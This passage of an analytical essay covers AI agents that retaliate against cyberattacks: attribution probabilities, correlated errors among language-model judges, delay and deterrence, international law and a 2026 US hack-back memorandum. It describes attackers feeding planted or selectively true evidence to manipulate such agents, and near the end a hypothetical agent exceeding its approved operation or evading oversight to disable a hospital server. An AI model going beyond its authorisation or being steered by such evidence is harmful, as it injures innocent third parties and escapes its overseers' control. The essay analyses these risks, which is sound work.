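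*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that agreement can even count against guilt. In its example of a police line-up, witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time, so each identification multiplies the odds of guilt by about four, like the firm's checks. But one line-up in a hundred is biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, and witnesses then pick him 90 percent of the time whether or not he is guilty. If the police start from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can make them 95 percent sure of his guilt. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

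The same calculation applies to the hospital. Suppose that in 5 percent of the cases where the hospital is innocent, an attacker has framed it so well that every check incriminates it. Three incriminating results out of three then give a probability of guilt of 0.69, the highest that unanimous results can produce. After ten out of ten, the probability falls to 0.35, because a guilty hospital would probably have passed one or two of the checks by luck. Unanimous results could give a probability of 0.9 only if such framing occurred in less than about 1 percent of the innocent cases.

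Gunn and colleagues point to a legal rule with the same logic. Under ancient Jewish law, a court acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to condemn him. The Talmud's explanation is that a sentence had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence, and no such hope remained once all the judges agreed.

A firm that asks several AI models to judge the evidence may not get independent opinions, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84 percent, below the best single model's 91 percent, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.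 At 0.77, averaging three forecasts is about as good as having 1.2 independent ones. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among the more accurate ones. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), Hu, He and colleagues arranged true social-media posts to suggest rumours. Majority votes and a reviewing model still accepted the rumours more than half the time.

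A check helps if the suspected intruder could not have influenced it, such as a phone call to the hospital's head of IT or traffic records held by its internet provider. If three results have brought the probability to 0.69, one such check raises it to just under 0.9 and a second to 0.97. These checks usually involve another organisation and take hours or days, which is the main reason for a delay.

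### What delay does to deterrence

In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers are deterred by how much attacking raises their risk of punishment. The strength of a deterrent is therefore the penalty multiplied by the difference between their chance of being punished if they attack and their chance if they don't. The model has no delays, but when punishment comes later, attackers also discount it.

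Suppose the penalty is 10. An agent that retaliates at once punishes 60 percent of guilty parties and 30 percent of innocent suspects, so attacking raises a suspect's expected penalty by 10 × (0.60 − 0.30), or 3. An agent that investigates for a day first punishes 90 percent of the guilty and 2 percent of the innocent. If attackers discount the future by 1 percent a day, the increase is then 10 × (0.90 − 0.02) × 0.99, or about 8.7. An attacker who stands to gain 5 would therefore be deterred only by the agent that waits.

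A discount of 1 percent a day is steep, since it makes a punishment a year away count for less than 3 percent as much as an immediate one. Even so, the slower response would remain the stronger deterrent with a delay of up to 107 days. That result depends on the gaps, which are invented. If nobody learns anything during a one-day wait, the gap stays at 0.3 and the deterrent falls from 3 to 2.97.

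Requiring several people to agree can also widen the gap. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* uses the same measure, which statisticians call Youden's J, to compare voting rules for an alliance of four states. In its simulations, majority voting usually did best and leaving the decision to one member did worst. If each member votes to retaliate after 80 percent of real attacks and 20 percent of false alarms, one member deciding alone gives a gap of 0.6. Requiring three votes out of four raises it to 0.79, but requiring all four cuts it to 0.41, because at least one member often votes against retaliating after a real attack. These figures assume members judge independently, which the paper calls highly unlikely.

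Requiring two votes out of four also gives a gap of 0.79, so it deters attackers as well as requiring three does. But with two votes the alliance retaliates after 18 percent of false alarms, compared with 3 percent with three. The extra retaliation falls on innocent parties, whom the firm should care about. The threshold accounts for them through its cost *C*, while the gap leaves them out.

### What waiting costs

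The only drawback of delay considered so far is that an impatient attacker gives less weight to a later punishment. A delayed punishment may also never arrive, or may arrive too late to matter.

By Friday the attacker may have abandoned the computer used in the attack, and may strike again from somewhere the firm has not blocked. Destroying that computer would cost the attacker only a few hundred dollars anyway, as Martin Libicki observes in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), written for RAND. Evidence also disappears during the wait. Systems overwrite old logs, and an innocent hospital that discovers the break-in may wipe and reinstall its server, destroying the traces that would have cleared it.

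Waiting also weakens the firm's means of response. Breaking into a server requires an unfixed flaw, and Libicki warns that no one can keep an unused stock of such flaws for long. An attacker who knows that a response is coming can also prepare for it. Libicki dates this risk from the moment the victim publicly names the attacker, so a victim that investigates quietly gives the attacker less warning. If the firm notifies the hospital during the delay, it gives an innocent hospital a chance to explain itself but also warns a guilty one.

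Finally, whoever has to approve the strike may lose the will to do it, which is the problem that commitment is meant to solve. The attacker may also mistake a late strike for new aggression and start a new round of attacks. Libicki adds that patriotic hackers may retaliate on their own while a government is still deliberating.

Suppose these risks together give the response a 20 percent chance of becoming useless each day. The deterrent is worth 8.7 after one day but only 2.7 on the fifth, less than the 3 from striking at once. At that rate, the firm should investigate for a day or two and then decide.

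### Responses that survive an attack

Nuclear strategists have thought most about the risk of losing the ability to respond while waiting. According to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023), the United States adopted a "launch-under-attack" option in 1979 because it feared that a Soviet first strike would destroy its land-based missiles. The missiles had to launch within 30 minutes of a warning. The launch sequence took at least five, which left at most 25 minutes to detect and assess the attack, reach the president and decide. A president who expects to lose the missiles has to decide before knowing whether the warning is true.

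If enough weapons will survive an attack, the president can wait to find out whether the warning is real. Submarines at sea are hard to destroy, and Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of the land-based missiles would also survive. Winnefeld (2019), an admiral who once commanded North American air and missile defence, builds on this in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. He would let the president order a response that starts a few hours later, using submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, and the forces would carry it out if the president were killed. An enemy would therefore gain nothing by killing the president quickly or by confusing the warning system.

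Science for Peace, a Canadian group, describes another proposal, "Retaliatory Launch Only After Detonation", under which crews would prepare to launch on a warning but receive the final order only if sensors detected a nuclear explosion at the predicted time. The missiles could launch within about a minute of the first detonation. Peace Magazine's *Change "Launch on Warning" Policy* adds that a government could adopt the rule by executive decision, without a treaty. The group bases its case on how small risks add up over time, since a 1 percent chance each year of acting on a false warning becomes a 26 percent chance over 30 years.

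According to an analysis by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a prompt nuclear strike might still help the United States in three situations: restoring deterrence after an enemy's nuclear strikes, destroying enemy weapons before their use, and using American weapons before an enemy destroys them or cuts off their commanders. Survivable forces weaken only the last reason. Politics has also favoured speed. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised the quick-launch posture, but neither changed it (National Security Archive, 2019).

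The case for speed is weaker in cyberspace. Libicki argues that retaliation can't disarm a hacker, who needs only a computer and a network connection. A state therefore has no reason to launch a first strike against its rival's hacking capability, and little reason to fear losing its own to one.

A company is more exposed because the intruder who wiped its records may also reach the agent meant to respond. The company can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the agent, the evidence and a contact list on a separate network. If this and similar precautions cut the daily chance of losing the response from 20 percent to 1 percent, the deterrent on the fifth day is worth 8.0 instead of 2.7.

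The nuclear proposals would delay retaliation until there is proof that an attack has happened, but the logistics firm already knows that it has lost its records and needs to know who is responsible. Baliga and colleagues open their paper with a remark by William Lynn, a former US deputy defence secretary, that "a missile comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not. Sensors can confirm a detonation in minutes, but attribution can take months, so a firm's means of response would have to survive much longer than a president's.

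### Clocks, evidence standards and veto windows

A fixed clock, an evidence standard and a veto window each have a weakness that an attacker can exploit. In the table, the clock lets the agent strike its main suspect after 72 hours, the evidence standard lets it strike when its estimate of the suspect's probability of guilt passes 0.9, and the veto window lets it strike after 72 hours unless somebody cancels the strike.

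| Attacker's method | Fixed clock | Evidence standard | Veto window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants consistent evidence against the hospital | Hits the hospital after 72 hours | Hits the hospital, perhaps within minutes | Hits the hospital unless somebody sees through the trick |
| Leaves ambiguous evidence | Hits whoever looks most suspicious | Never strikes | Hits the main suspect unless somebody objects |
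| Abandons the server after a day | Hits an empty machine | May strike in time if the checks are quick | Hits an empty machine |
| Frames the hospital and cuts the firm's communications | Hits the hospital after 72 hours | Hits the hospital if the planted evidence has arrived | Hits the hospital because nobody can cancel |

A fixed waiting period gives people time to calm down and slows an exchange between two automatic systems, much as a trading halt slows a falling market, but it doesn't add evidence by itself. An evidence standard, under which the agent retaliates once the evidence is strong enough, fits the stakes when the evidence is genuine. But anyone who can forge the evidence also controls the timing, and can have the agent strike before anyone at the firm has read the first alert.

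The value of a veto window depends on what can be inferred from silence. In Winnefeld's plan, silence from the president is strong evidence of a real attack. If a real attack would cut off the president and every successor half the time, and a false alarm would coincide with such a loss one time in a thousand, silence multiplies the odds of a real attack by 500. Winnefeld accepts that the plan would fail if a false warning and a launch order coincided with the loss of either the command system or the president (with no successor at hand), but considers this extremely unlikely.

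Winnefeld's default is a bad one to copy because silence is no evidence of guilt or innocence: the logistics firm's head of security is just as likely to be on holiday in either case. If the probability that the hospital is guilty is still 0.2 when the window closes, the strike goes ahead at an average loss of 7, seven times what the firm would have gained by hitting a guilty hospital.

An attacker can also stop a veto from getting through. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that somebody might feed a convincing false warning into several systems, provoke a delayed launch order and then disrupt communications so that the president can't cancel it. They reply that after a false warning nothing has been bombed, so other channels would still work and the delay would give people time to use them. A company has fewer channels, and an intruder in its network may already control the email account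 that the head of security would use to send the veto.

The firm can cover some of these weaknesses by combining the designs. It could require a probability above 0.9, at least one check from outside the intruder's reach, and a wait of at least 72 hours even if the evidence arrives sooner. It could also strike only if a person explicitly approves. An attacker would then have to corrupt an outside source, keep up the deception for three days and fool a person. The combination still would not deter a guilty attacker who leaves ambiguous evidence, keeping the probability at, say, 0.8. The firm is right not to strike at that level, since a strike would lose 1 on average, so it has to rely on containment and referral to the police.

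## International law: when a response is lawful

International law reserves most rights of self-help for states. It gives the logistics firm no right to disable a server abroad, and whether the firm commits a crime by trying depends on domestic hacking law. If the firm's government took over the case and used its own AI agent, it could try to justify a response under five bodies of law.

| Body of law | Trigger | Who may act | Timing | Limit on size |
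|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts) | Any unwelcome act | Any state | At any time | None, as long as the response breaks no obligation |
| Countermeasures | Another state's breach of an obligation | The injured state | After a demand and usually notice, until the other state complies | Commensurate with the injury |
| Necessity | Grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, whatever its source | The endangered state | While the danger lasts | Only what averts the danger, without serious harm to another state's essential interests |
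| Self-defence | An armed attack | The attacked state and allies who help it | During the attack or very soon after | Only what it takes to end the attack |
| Reprisals in war | An enemy's serious breach of the laws of war | A state at war, by decision of its top leaders | After a warning, until the enemy complies | In proportion to the breach, and never against protected people |

### Unfriendly acts that break no rule

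Retorsion can include restricting diplomatic contacts, imposing embargoes and withdrawing voluntary aid, according to the International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that drafted the modern rules on state responsibility. In a paper for NATO's cyber defence centre, *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, Stroppa (2023) concludes that retorsion is the only kind of self-help that states might cautiously leave to autonomous systems. A state doesn't have to prove who was responsible before using retorsion, and the law doesn't limit its purpose or duration.

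Retorsion is therefore the only one of the five that permits pure punishment. The agent could block all traffic from the hospital's country within a second, and the government could cancel an aid grant on Friday out of anger. If the hospital later turned out to be innocent, the government would owe it no compensation.

The agent would still have to know which acts are lawful. An embargo may breach a trade treaty, and reading files on a foreign server may be treated as espionage only as long as the data isn't damaged. Stroppa suggests that an agent could open a way into the attacker's network, leave it unused and let people decide what to do next. That seems risky, because research she cites shows that governments tend to regard cyber espionage as a violation of their sovereignty, and a hospital technician who finds the intruder can't know that it is only waiting for orders.

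### Countermeasures: pressure, but not punishment

A government can try to justify an otherwise unlawful act, such as disrupting computers in another country, as a countermeasure. Articles 49 to 54 of the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility set the conditions.

Under Article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only to make the responsible state stop its wrongful act and repair the damage. The International Law Commission describes this purpose as inducement, not punishment. If the responsible state refuses to make reparation, the injured state may take countermeasures even after the attack has ended. Otherwise, a state could avoid them by stopping its attack before the injured state responded.

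The law therefore allows the government to use a countermeasure to compel compliance, including compensation for the lost records, but not to punish, take revenge or gain reputation. Deterring future attackers may be a welcome side effect, but it is not the permitted aim.

A government that retaliates against the wrong state "acts at its peril", in the Commission's words. If its agent identified that state with 94 percent confidence and was wrong, the government has itself broken the law, however careful it was. The same applies if the response breaches an obligation to a third state. Bystanders who only lose business because trade or transit has stopped generally have no claim.

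Countermeasures are also available only against states. If a criminal gang used the hospital's server, the government would have to show that the gang acted on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that this test is demanding. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that financing, organising and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning its operations did not amount to enough control.

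The choice of target matters even when a state is clearly guilty. Article 50 rules out responses that use force or that breach fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals, or peremptory norms, which no state may set aside. It also protects diplomats and agreed procedures for settling disputes, so that the two sides can keep talking. If patients depend on the hospital's server, the human-rights rule probably forbids targeting it.

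However, the government doesn't have to answer a cyberattack with another one. It could freeze the responsible state's assets or suspend its airline's landing rights. Both would be easier to undo than damage to a server, and Article 49 requires states to choose reversible measures as far as possible. The Commission warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

### A delay with an exit

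Article 52 also requires the injured government, before it responds, to demand that the other state stop and make reparation, and then to give notice that it has decided on countermeasures and offer to negotiate. The article sets no fixed waiting period, and the International Law Commission accepts that the demand and the notice may be sent together, shortly before the response. But the other state must have some opportunity to reply, so that it can explain itself if it is innocent or settle if it is not.

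A government may skip the notice and the offer to negotiate if it has to act urgently to preserve its rights. In the Commission's example, the offending state could withdraw its money from the victim's banks before the victim can freeze it. Nuclear planners who fear losing their missiles face the same pressure to act early, but a government can lift a mistaken freeze the next day, unlike a missile launch, which it can't undo.

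Even an urgent countermeasure requires the initial demand. An agent that emailed a demand to a foreign ministry and struck one second later might satisfy the wording of Article 52 but would defeat its purpose, since nobody at the ministry could have read the message.

Not all states accept a duty to give notice and negotiate before taking countermeasures. In a United Nations debate on the Articles, one delegation objected that existing law contained no such duty. Stroppa points to statements by Canada, Israel, Norway, Britain and the United States between 2020 and 2022 on urgent countermeasures in cyberspace. If governments treat every cyberattack as urgent, the exception for urgent cases will remove the duty in practice.

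Under Article 53, the injured state must end its countermeasures as soon as the other state has complied with its obligations. Under Article 52, it must also suspend them if the wrongful act has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states, unless the other state obstructs the proceedings.

These rules conflict with Schelling's advice on commitment. A countermeasure is unlawful if it continues after the other state has complied, and one that nobody can call off may do that. A government could announce an automatic countermeasure in advance, but would have to keep a way to stop it.

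The rules resemble contrite tit-for-tat. A state that takes a lawful countermeasure stays in good standing, and the wrongdoer has no right to retaliate, so the exchange should end after one reply. The rules also share that strategy's weakness, because each state initially judges its own case. If each believes the other started the dispute, both can describe all their retaliation as countermeasures.

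Article 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility leaves open how far uninjured states may join in countermeasures. In 2001 the International Law Commission called state practice on this limited and "embryonic", so it is unclear whether allied states' agents could lawfully retaliate for one another.

### Necessity: acting without a culprit

Countermeasures are of little use during an attack whose source is unknown. A state may still be able to rely on necessity, which does not require a wrongdoer. Necessity allows a state to break an obligation temporarily if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril.

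If the wiping of the firm's records threatened the whole country's supply of medicines and blocking the traffic didn't help, the government could argue that it had to disable the hospital's server at once, whoever controlled it. Losing ordinary shipping records would hardly be serious enough. The argument would fail if the government had helped to cause the danger, or if disabling the server seriously impaired another state's essential interests, which may include the care of the hospital's patients.

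Necessity can justify interception but not retaliation, because the danger is over once the wiping stops. Stroppa reports that France also limits the plea of necessity to peaceful measures and treats each use as a political decision on the particular case. That leaves little room for a standing authorisation.

### Self-defence: waiting too long

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence against an armed attack, a term the International Court of Justice reserves for the gravest uses of force. O'Meara (2025) argues in *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context* that a purely cyber operation can qualify, because the Court has said that the Charter's rules apply regardless of the weapon used.

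Governments disagree about how severe the effects of a cyber operation must be to justify self-defence. According to Stroppa, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain require death, injury or physical damage. France, Norway and Singapore accept that severe harm to critical infrastructure may sometimes be enough, while the United States claims a right of self-defence against potentially any illegal use of force. As of 2023, when Stroppa wrote, no state had publicly called a cyber operation an armed attack. The loss of one firm's shipping records would fall well short of the threshold under most of these views.

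Where self-defence applies, a victim can lose the right by waiting too long. The victim must respond during the attack or immediately afterwards. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, calls this period a reasonable window of time. The length of the window depends on the context and on how prepared the victim was. A forceful response that comes too late is an unlawful armed reprisal.

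Suppose a cyberattack kills people and investigators need three months to prove which state was responsible. A countermeasure in the fourth month would still be in time if that state refused to make reparation, but a destructive strike then would look like revenge unless more attacks were on the way. The victim can therefore lose its right to use force while waiting for evidence that would make its response more accurate.

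Some lawyers would relax these limits. A minority of the *Tallinn Manual* experts would allow forcible countermeasures against uses of force too small to count as an armed attack. Most of the experts would let a state act before an imminent attack if waiting would leave it unable to defend itself, though other lawyers reject anticipatory self-defence altogether. An agent could act quickly enough to use that last opportunity, but it would first have to establish that an attack was coming.

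### Reprisals in war

In a war between states, a reprisal is a normally unlawful act that answers an enemy's breach of the laws of war and presses the enemy to stop. It is close to the everyday idea of an eye for an eye, but treaties prohibit reprisals against many possible targets. The International Law Commission notes that the Geneva Conventions and their 1977 protocol prohibit reprisals against defined classes of protected people, including the wounded, the sick and medical staff. A hospital is therefore not a lawful target for a reprisal, even if the enemy has attacked hospitals.

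Customary law allows reprisals against the remaining targets only as a last resort, after a warning and a decision at the highest level of government. The reprisals must end when the enemy complies with the law. An agent that responded to each violation with one of its own, on its own authority, would break these rules even if it always identified the violator correctly.

If the enemy is using the hospital's server to launch attacks, the ordinary rules on targeting apply instead. Under those rules, whether the server is a lawful target depends on how it is being used now, not on earlier attacks launched from it.

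### Three kinds of proportionality

Suppose the agent plans to shut down, for a day, a foreign ministry's data centre that also hosts a clinic's appointment system. Whether the shutdown is proportionate depends on which body of law applies.

A countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, given the seriousness of the breach and the rights at stake. The International Law Commission illustrates the test with a dispute over air routes. France had refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on flights from the US west coast to Paris. The United States answered with a ban on Air France flights to Los Angeles. In 1978 a tribunal held that the ban was not clearly disproportionate, even though it could cost the French more than the refusal cost the Americans, because an important principle was also at stake.

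The International Court of Justice reached the opposite result in 1997. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube, and the Court found this response disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. A countermeasure can be disproportionate even if nothing milder would have persuaded the other state to comply.

In self-defence, proportionality depends on how much force is needed to end the attack, which may be more or less than the attacker used. Margulies gives the example of a state that damages machinery at one defence plant through its control system. The victim could attack the control systems of several of the attacker's defence plants, but destroying the attacker's entire power grid would be disproportionate.

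The test for attacks during a war weighs civilian harm against military advantage, so the size of the earlier injury is irrelevant. Shutting down the data centre would be unlawful if it brought little military advantage and left the clinic's patients without treatment, even if the enemy had done much worse.

Margulies reads the air-routes decision as giving victims some leeway, which he calls a margin of appreciation. He argues that if the law required a response to match the original harm exactly, careful states would do less than the law allowed to be safe, and their responses would be too weak to change anyone's behaviour. He would therefore let a victim exceed the original harm by a modest amount.

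Margulies's leeway could be dangerous in a longer exchange, because small excesses compound if both sides add them. It is safe only if the wrongdoer doesn't respond in turn.

### Can a machine apply these rules?

Stroppa argues that autonomous systems cannot reliably decide whether an act was wrongful, which state was responsible or how much force is proportionate. They may also fail to notice when they should stop. She concludes that people must keep some control over any response that would be unlawful without a special justification.

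She wrote in 2023 that qualitative assessments could not be encoded in a computer program. Language models now make such assessments routinely, but it is still unclear whether they make them well enough. The evidence may be in intelligence files the agent is never given, and an attacker can select true facts that point to the wrong culprit. Some decisions, such as whether to offer negotiations or which national interests are essential, also belong to governments for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

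The effects of an agent that responds to attacks are also harder to predict than those of one built for a planned operation. In the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law*, Samuli Haataja treats autonomous systems as tools that people use and judges them mainly by their effects. He argues that the planners of an offensive operation generally know what effects to expect, so they can design the system to act lawfully. In defence, the attacker determines when the system responds and, by choosing whose server to attack from, may also determine the target of the response.

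Governments have said little about this problem. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, describe separate UN talks on autonomous weapons and on cyber operations, and note that participants in the weapons talks avoid the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. States have said more about countermeasures in general. Lahmann, in *Countermeasures* (2020), observes that a growing number of states consider them the most feasible response to a hostile cyber operation. Stroppa lists sixteen states that had accepted their use in cyberspace by 2022, while China remained cautious.

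The same states disagree about evidence. France, Britain and the United States say they need not disclose the evidence behind an attribution. The Netherlands holds that a state using force in self-defence must be sufficiently certain who attacked it, and that it bears a heavy burden of proof. If the government operating an agent keeps its evidence secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether the agent's response was justified or a mistake.

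Nayak and colleagues explain that a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as a military cyber command, whether a person or a machine carries them out, so a government can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

### Margulies's conditions for acting at machine speed

Margulies accepts that autonomous agents have serious flaws. A few white specks on a photograph can make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. An agent trained on past analyses may also blame Iran by default when the attack came from elsewhere. He still wants to let states use such agents, because requiring people to assess every attack as it happens could leave victims unable to respond.

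Margulies's best example is an all-out cyberattack on a power grid. The victim may have no time to check whether its firewalls are holding or whether a mild response would be enough. Margulies would let the victim test these options beforehand and build the results into the agent. He accepts that some attacks are less urgent. If officials find malicious emails before anyone has opened the attachments, they have time to warn staff and search the network, so immediate force would be unlawful.

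In return for its margin of appreciation, the state would have to take four precautions where feasible: reconnaissance, coordination, repairs and review.

Reconnaissance means mapping a rival's networks before any attack, by espionage if necessary. In Margulies's example, a state hides an autonomous program in a rival's government network. When the rival attacks, the program identifies the source and strikes back on a similar scale. Without the program, the state might have blamed somebody else. This could greatly improve attribution, but only for attackers the state already watches, and the state is unlikely to have mapped the hospital's network. A rival that finds the program may also reasonably think the state is preparing to attack. If all states followed this advice, they would have weapons hidden in one another's networks.

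Coordination means having several different systems check one another's conclusions. Margulies contrasts this with the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which software pushed the plane's nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. As with the firm's own checks, coordination helps only if the systems don't all rely on evidence that the attacker could have planted.

Margulies's repair condition would require the responding state to help fix any collateral damage, for instance by sending a software patch. This would suit a response that accidentally disables an office network in a neutral country, but a patch can't undo the harm to a patient who missed an operation. Margulies accepts that irreversible harm still counts against the response. He also admits that the repair condition is the least practical of his conditions and the furthest from existing law. States may not want to share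 patches with their rivals, so he suggests using a neutral intermediary similar to the Red Cross.

Review means an independent investigation after something goes wrong, with civilian engineers involved where necessary. The investigators could change the agent's inputs one at a time to find out what caused the mistake. Their findings might prevent the same mistake from harming another hospital, but they would come too late to stop two automatic systems that had already begun attacking each other.

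Margulies acknowledges that his proposal goes beyond current law. He presents a separate duty to take precautions outside armed conflict as something the law is moving towards. He argues more strongly that precautions matter as evidence, because a state that has taken them can more easily show that it tried to respond proportionately. Taking precautions would not excuse a state for blaming the wrong state.

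Nayak and colleagues propose a stricter test. They score systems from 0 to 1 on how well the state can understand, predict and override them, how much time it has to intervene, and whether it can audit their actions afterwards. The pass mark rises with the chance that the target is civilian, from 0.875 when that chance is 85 percent to 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian, such as a hospital. All eleven real operations they scored failed to reach either mark. A hypothetical, well-supervised defensive system scored 0.91, enough for the lower mark but not the higher. The researchers chose the weights and pass marks themselves, so the results depend on their judgement of how much control a state should have and are not evidence that this judgement is right.

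## Authorisation schemes: who may approve a response

International law determines which responses a state can justify, but each state decides which of its officials may order one, and whether companies or machines may carry it out. Several governments have written rules on this, which are good evidence of how they intend authorisation to work but weaker evidence of what happens in practice, especially when a programme is new or partly secret.

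### The American memorandum of August 2026

On 12 August 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that allows private companies to hack foreign criminal groups on behalf of the US government. The memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), orders the National Coordination Center, a federal body, to set up the programme. Companies that pass vetting sign a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. They can then take part in surveillance operations, which secretly enter other people's computers to gather information, and in effects operations, which disrupt, damage or destroy systems or data.

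Suppose the logistics firm is American. The memorandum gives it no right to touch the hospital's server, but it can pass its evidence to a participating company under a commercial agreement. That company submits a proposed operation, called a package, to the Center. Two executive directors, one from each department, review every package, and the company may act only after receiving written approval and direction. This is per-act approval, with no exception for emergencies in the published text. A company that discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure must notify the Center at once. It may still take any defensive steps that were already lawful, but it gains no right to strike first.

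The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, note that the memorandum leaves open whether someone more senior could approve one. They think the limit is probably meant to keep companies from triggering escalation between states.

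Below that limit, the memorandum hardly restricts the size or timing of a response. The programme may target a foreign group that commits cybercrime against Americans or American interests. An operation doesn't have to stop an attack in progress or match the harm the group has done, so the programme could cover retaliation as well as interception. The nearest thing to a proportionality rule is a general instruction to respect the country's international obligations, which include the law of countermeasures.

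A company that discovers it has gone beyond the approved operation must stop, limit the damage to privacy and notify the Center. The memorandum's only examples are operations that hit a US person, a computer in the United States, or a computer under a US person's control. The foreign hospital has less protection. If the package named the hospital's server because everyone thought it belonged to the criminals, disabling it would be within the approved limits, so the duty to stop would not apply. If the company then came to believe that patients might die, it would have to notify the Center, but the memorandum does not expressly require it to stop while waiting for an answer.

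The two departments may also require a company to put up a bond of at least $1 million, which it would lose by breaking its contract. The bond gives companies a reason to follow instructions but does little for the hospital, because the memorandum does not set the money aside for injured outsiders and creates no rights enforceable in court.

### A presumption about who is a criminal

The programme excludes any group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or operates wholly under a government's direction. Officials must assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

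If "clear" means a probability of 90 percent, a group 80 percent likely to be a state unit would remain a permitted target. The word "wholly" widens the programme further, because a group that takes some orders from a spy agency and also robs banks for itself would qualify even if the intelligence about it were perfect. Cooper and Chertoff suspect this is deliberate, since governments often use criminal groups as proxies and the link is difficult to prove.

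The presumption deals with a group's relationship to a state. It does not specify how sure the directors must be that the group carried out an attack, or that a particular server belongs to it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* asks what level of confidence an approval will require, and what will happen when criminals share a server with legitimate users. The published text does not answer these questions, though a classified annex may.

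### How the United States got here

For decades, American law has prohibited almost all hacking back by companies. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to damage one deliberately, with no exception for victims. In 2017 Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have given some victims a defence against prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt a continuing attack. He introduced a new version in 2019, but neither bill became law. Victims would have had to notify the FBI and wait for an acknowledgement, but would not have needed its approval. They would not have been allowed to destroy other people's data.

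Until 2018, Presidential Policy Directive 20 required agencies to consult one another about cyber operations so that they did not interfere with each other's work. Trump's first administration then replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which was supposed to let military commanders operate more freely. The 2026 memorandum brings back consultation for the new programme, in a process that includes law enforcement, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, the Treasury and War. Cooper and Chertoff suggest that the government may have recognised a need to move more slowly as it adds private companies.

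The companies' role was unclear until shortly before the memorandum. A national strategy in March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector", but the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then said he was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns, according to Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026). The resulting scheme gives victims less freedom than the failed bills would have, because it gives them no right to act for themselves, but it allows the companies that do act to cause much more damage.

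Its legal basis is an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for lawfully authorised law-enforcement and intelligence activity. Cooper and Chertoff point out that no court has directly ruled on whether this protects a private company working for the government. The memorandum's wording adds to the doubt, because it authorises companies to conduct operations but elsewhere lets each director approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments", which might not include contractors.

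The directors had 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to agree detailed procedures. It is not publicly clear whether they did. Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still preparing the program and had not resolved how to pay or protect the companies. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish the procedures, so they may exist in secret. But an operation can go ahead only if the procedures are in place and there are directors to approve it.

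### Software in an approval scheme

The memorandum does not mention AI agents, but it tells the Center to use automation to streamline the programme "wherever appropriate". Under these rules, software cannot replace the directors' approval, but it could look for targets, draft packages and summarise the evidence. If it produced 200 packages a day, a director who worked eight hours without a break would have less than two and a half minutes for each. The directors would still sign, but their approval would be a weaker safeguard. How much weaker would depend on how well people check a machine's advice.

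An agent might also carry out the approved operation. How much it decides would then depend on how broad a package can be, which the memorandum doesn't define. If a package names one server and one command, the directors have approved the act itself. If it allows a company to disrupt a group's servers for a month, the company's agent would choose which servers to attack and when, under a single standing authorisation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks how much discretion companies will have within an approved operation, and who will decide when conditions change quickly.

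Lawyers have warned companies about agents that go beyond their limits. Cooper and Chertoff argue that an agent which evades its restrictions or human oversight is by definition acting outside government supervision, so the company may lose any protection the government's approval gave it. They cite a recent Supreme Court decision, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, which denies contractors immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *License to Hack?* (2026) that an agent could cause a company to lose its bond or expose it to lawsuits "at machine speed".

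Suppose the directors approve an operation against one criminal server, and the agent follows a connection from there to the hospital and disables its server too. The approval did not cover the hospital, so the company can't easily use it as a defence. The company therefore has a strong reason to restrict the agent technically, for example by blocking every address outside the package. That incentive is much weaker if the hospital's address was in the package from the start. Defense One notes that the memorandum does not explain who is responsible when a contractor follows an approved plan based on wrong intelligence.

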